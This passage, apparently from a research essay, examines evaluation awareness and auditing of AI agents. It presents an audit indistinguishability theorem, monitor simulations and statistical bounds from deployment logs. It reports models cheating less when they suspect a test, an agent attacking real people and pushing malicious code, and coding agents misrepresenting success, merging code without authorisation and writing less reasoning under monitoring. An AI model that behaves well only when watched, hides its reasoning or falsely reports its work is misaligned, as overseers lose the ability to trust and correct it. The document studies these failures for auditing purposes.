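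If a model's reasoning mentions possible evaluation in 96% of tests, that does not show that the model can recognise tests, because the rate might be just as high in ordinary sessions. The auditor needs the rate in both settings. A model that recognises every test might still behave the same way in tests as in ordinary sessions.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Two Claude models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

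The line was therefore a state variable for Fable 5.2, at least on this task. But both versions of the task were tests, so 34% is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in ordinary work. The obvious trap may itself have been a cue that the task was a test. On a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. When peralice tried an ordinary benchmark task with an accidental flaw, Fable 5.2 exploited it.

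*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares tests with records of real use, in long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, which was positive if the description was correct and negative if it was wrong. The models seem to have responded to the test's apparent purpose, and an auditor who varied only whether they were told they were being tested would have missed that.

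Other evidence suggests instead that tests make a model look safer than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work in which removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

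Suspicion of being tested can also make an agent behave worse during the test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

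Newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at noticing tests. Either explanation would account for good test results, so more results of the same kind will not show which is right.

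### Two worlds with the same audit

In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) show how this ambiguity affects the decision whether to release an agent or an update. They imagine two worlds in which the audit record has the same distribution, but the update is safe in one and will cause harm after release in the other. For example, a hospital might give on-call clinicians temporary permission to export records. In the safe world, every permission expires before the next shift. In the harmful one, a separate program that does not appear in the audit record renews some of them.

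A decision rule takes the audit record and chooses to deploy, hold or abstain, perhaps partly at random. If it abstains with probability r, then in at least one of the two worlds it makes the wrong decision with probability at least (1 − r)/2. The proof is short:

1. The rule's input has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any randomness it adds. Its decisions therefore have the same distribution too. Let p be the probability of deploying and q the probability of holding.
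2. Deploying is wrong in the harmful world and holding is wrong in the safe one, so the two error rates are p and q.
3. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of p and q is at least (1 − r)/2.

A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. Better analysis of the same record cannot lower this minimum. A rule that always holds makes no errors in the harmful world but is always wrong in the safe one.

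Behera and Payal acknowledge that the theorem applies a standard argument. They also simulated 272 pairs of worlds, each with a safe and a harmful version, covering access permissions, scheduling and a shared server. They designed the two versions to produce identical audit records, and over 50 rounds of updates per pair, all 13,600 records matched. Nine decision rules, given the same random numbers in both versions, therefore made identical decisions in each pair. This confirms that the simulation works, but does not show how often real audits face such pairs.

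They then gave a monitor fresh outcomes from after release, labelled by the group of people affected. The monitor calculates a range for each group's rate of harm. It approves the update if every range lies at or below 15%, stops it if any range lies entirely above 15%, and otherwise remains undecided. The results were:

| Outcomes sought | Safe updates approved | Harmful updates stopped |
|---|---|---|
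| 100 | 0% | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 63.2% |
| 2,500 | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

All the other updates were undecided. The monitor needs this much data partly because its ranges must stay valid no matter how often someone checks them. When there are two groups and one has 1,000 outcomes, that group's range extends about 9.5 percentage points either side of its observed rate. An ordinary 95% margin for a single check would be about 2.2 points at a harm rate of 15%.

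In a harder set of simulations, the researchers varied how far the harm rate was from 15%, how rare the affected group was and how many outcomes went missing. The monitor met their standard for reliability in only 4 of 18 settings, even with 20,000 outcomes sought. With a less conservative way of calculating the ranges, it met the standard in 9.

### What deployment records add

Records of ordinary work provide the missing observations at T = 0. Suppose an auditor reviews 3,000 independent decisions from ordinary use and finds no harmful action. If the true rate of harmful actions were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 0.1%. If the auditor finds no harmful action in n decisions, the bound is roughly 3/n for large n.

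A few thousand ordinary decisions can thus show what an agent does when it is not being tested, which no number of tests can do, but the calculation depends on several assumptions. Behera and Payal's monitor depends on similar ones.

- **The decisions are independent.** If the 3,000 decisions come from 300 sessions of ten, and a hidden variable makes a whole session harmful or harmless, the auditor has only 300 independent observations and the bound is about 1%.
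- **The reviewer recognises every harmful action.** If the reviewer misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 0.2%.
- **The sample represents the decisions that matter.** Records must not go missing more often when harm occurs. A bound for all customers may also hide a problem in a small group. If 2% of customers belong to the group, about 60 of the decisions concern them, and the bound for that group is about 4.9%.
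- **The rate stays the same.** A new model version, different customers or an instruction that takes effect next month could all change it.
- **The agent does not behave differently when someone is recording it.** OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网 reports. If a shop records only some sessions and the agent can tell which, the recorded sessions place no limit on the others. If the shop records every session, there are no others to worry about.

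Even if all these assumptions hold, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 harmful actions in a million decisions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million decisions with no harmful actions.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents had merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. OpenAI now uses monitoring during deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

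Deployment records can also help the auditor tell whether the agent responds to test cues. If the refund agent approved 30% of unflagged requests in tests but 50% in ordinary use, it would have to be responding to some difference between the two. That might be a cue that reveals the test, or a difference between invented customers and real ones. The auditor could copy features of the real requests into the test requests, a few at a time, and see which ones raise the approval rate towards 50%.
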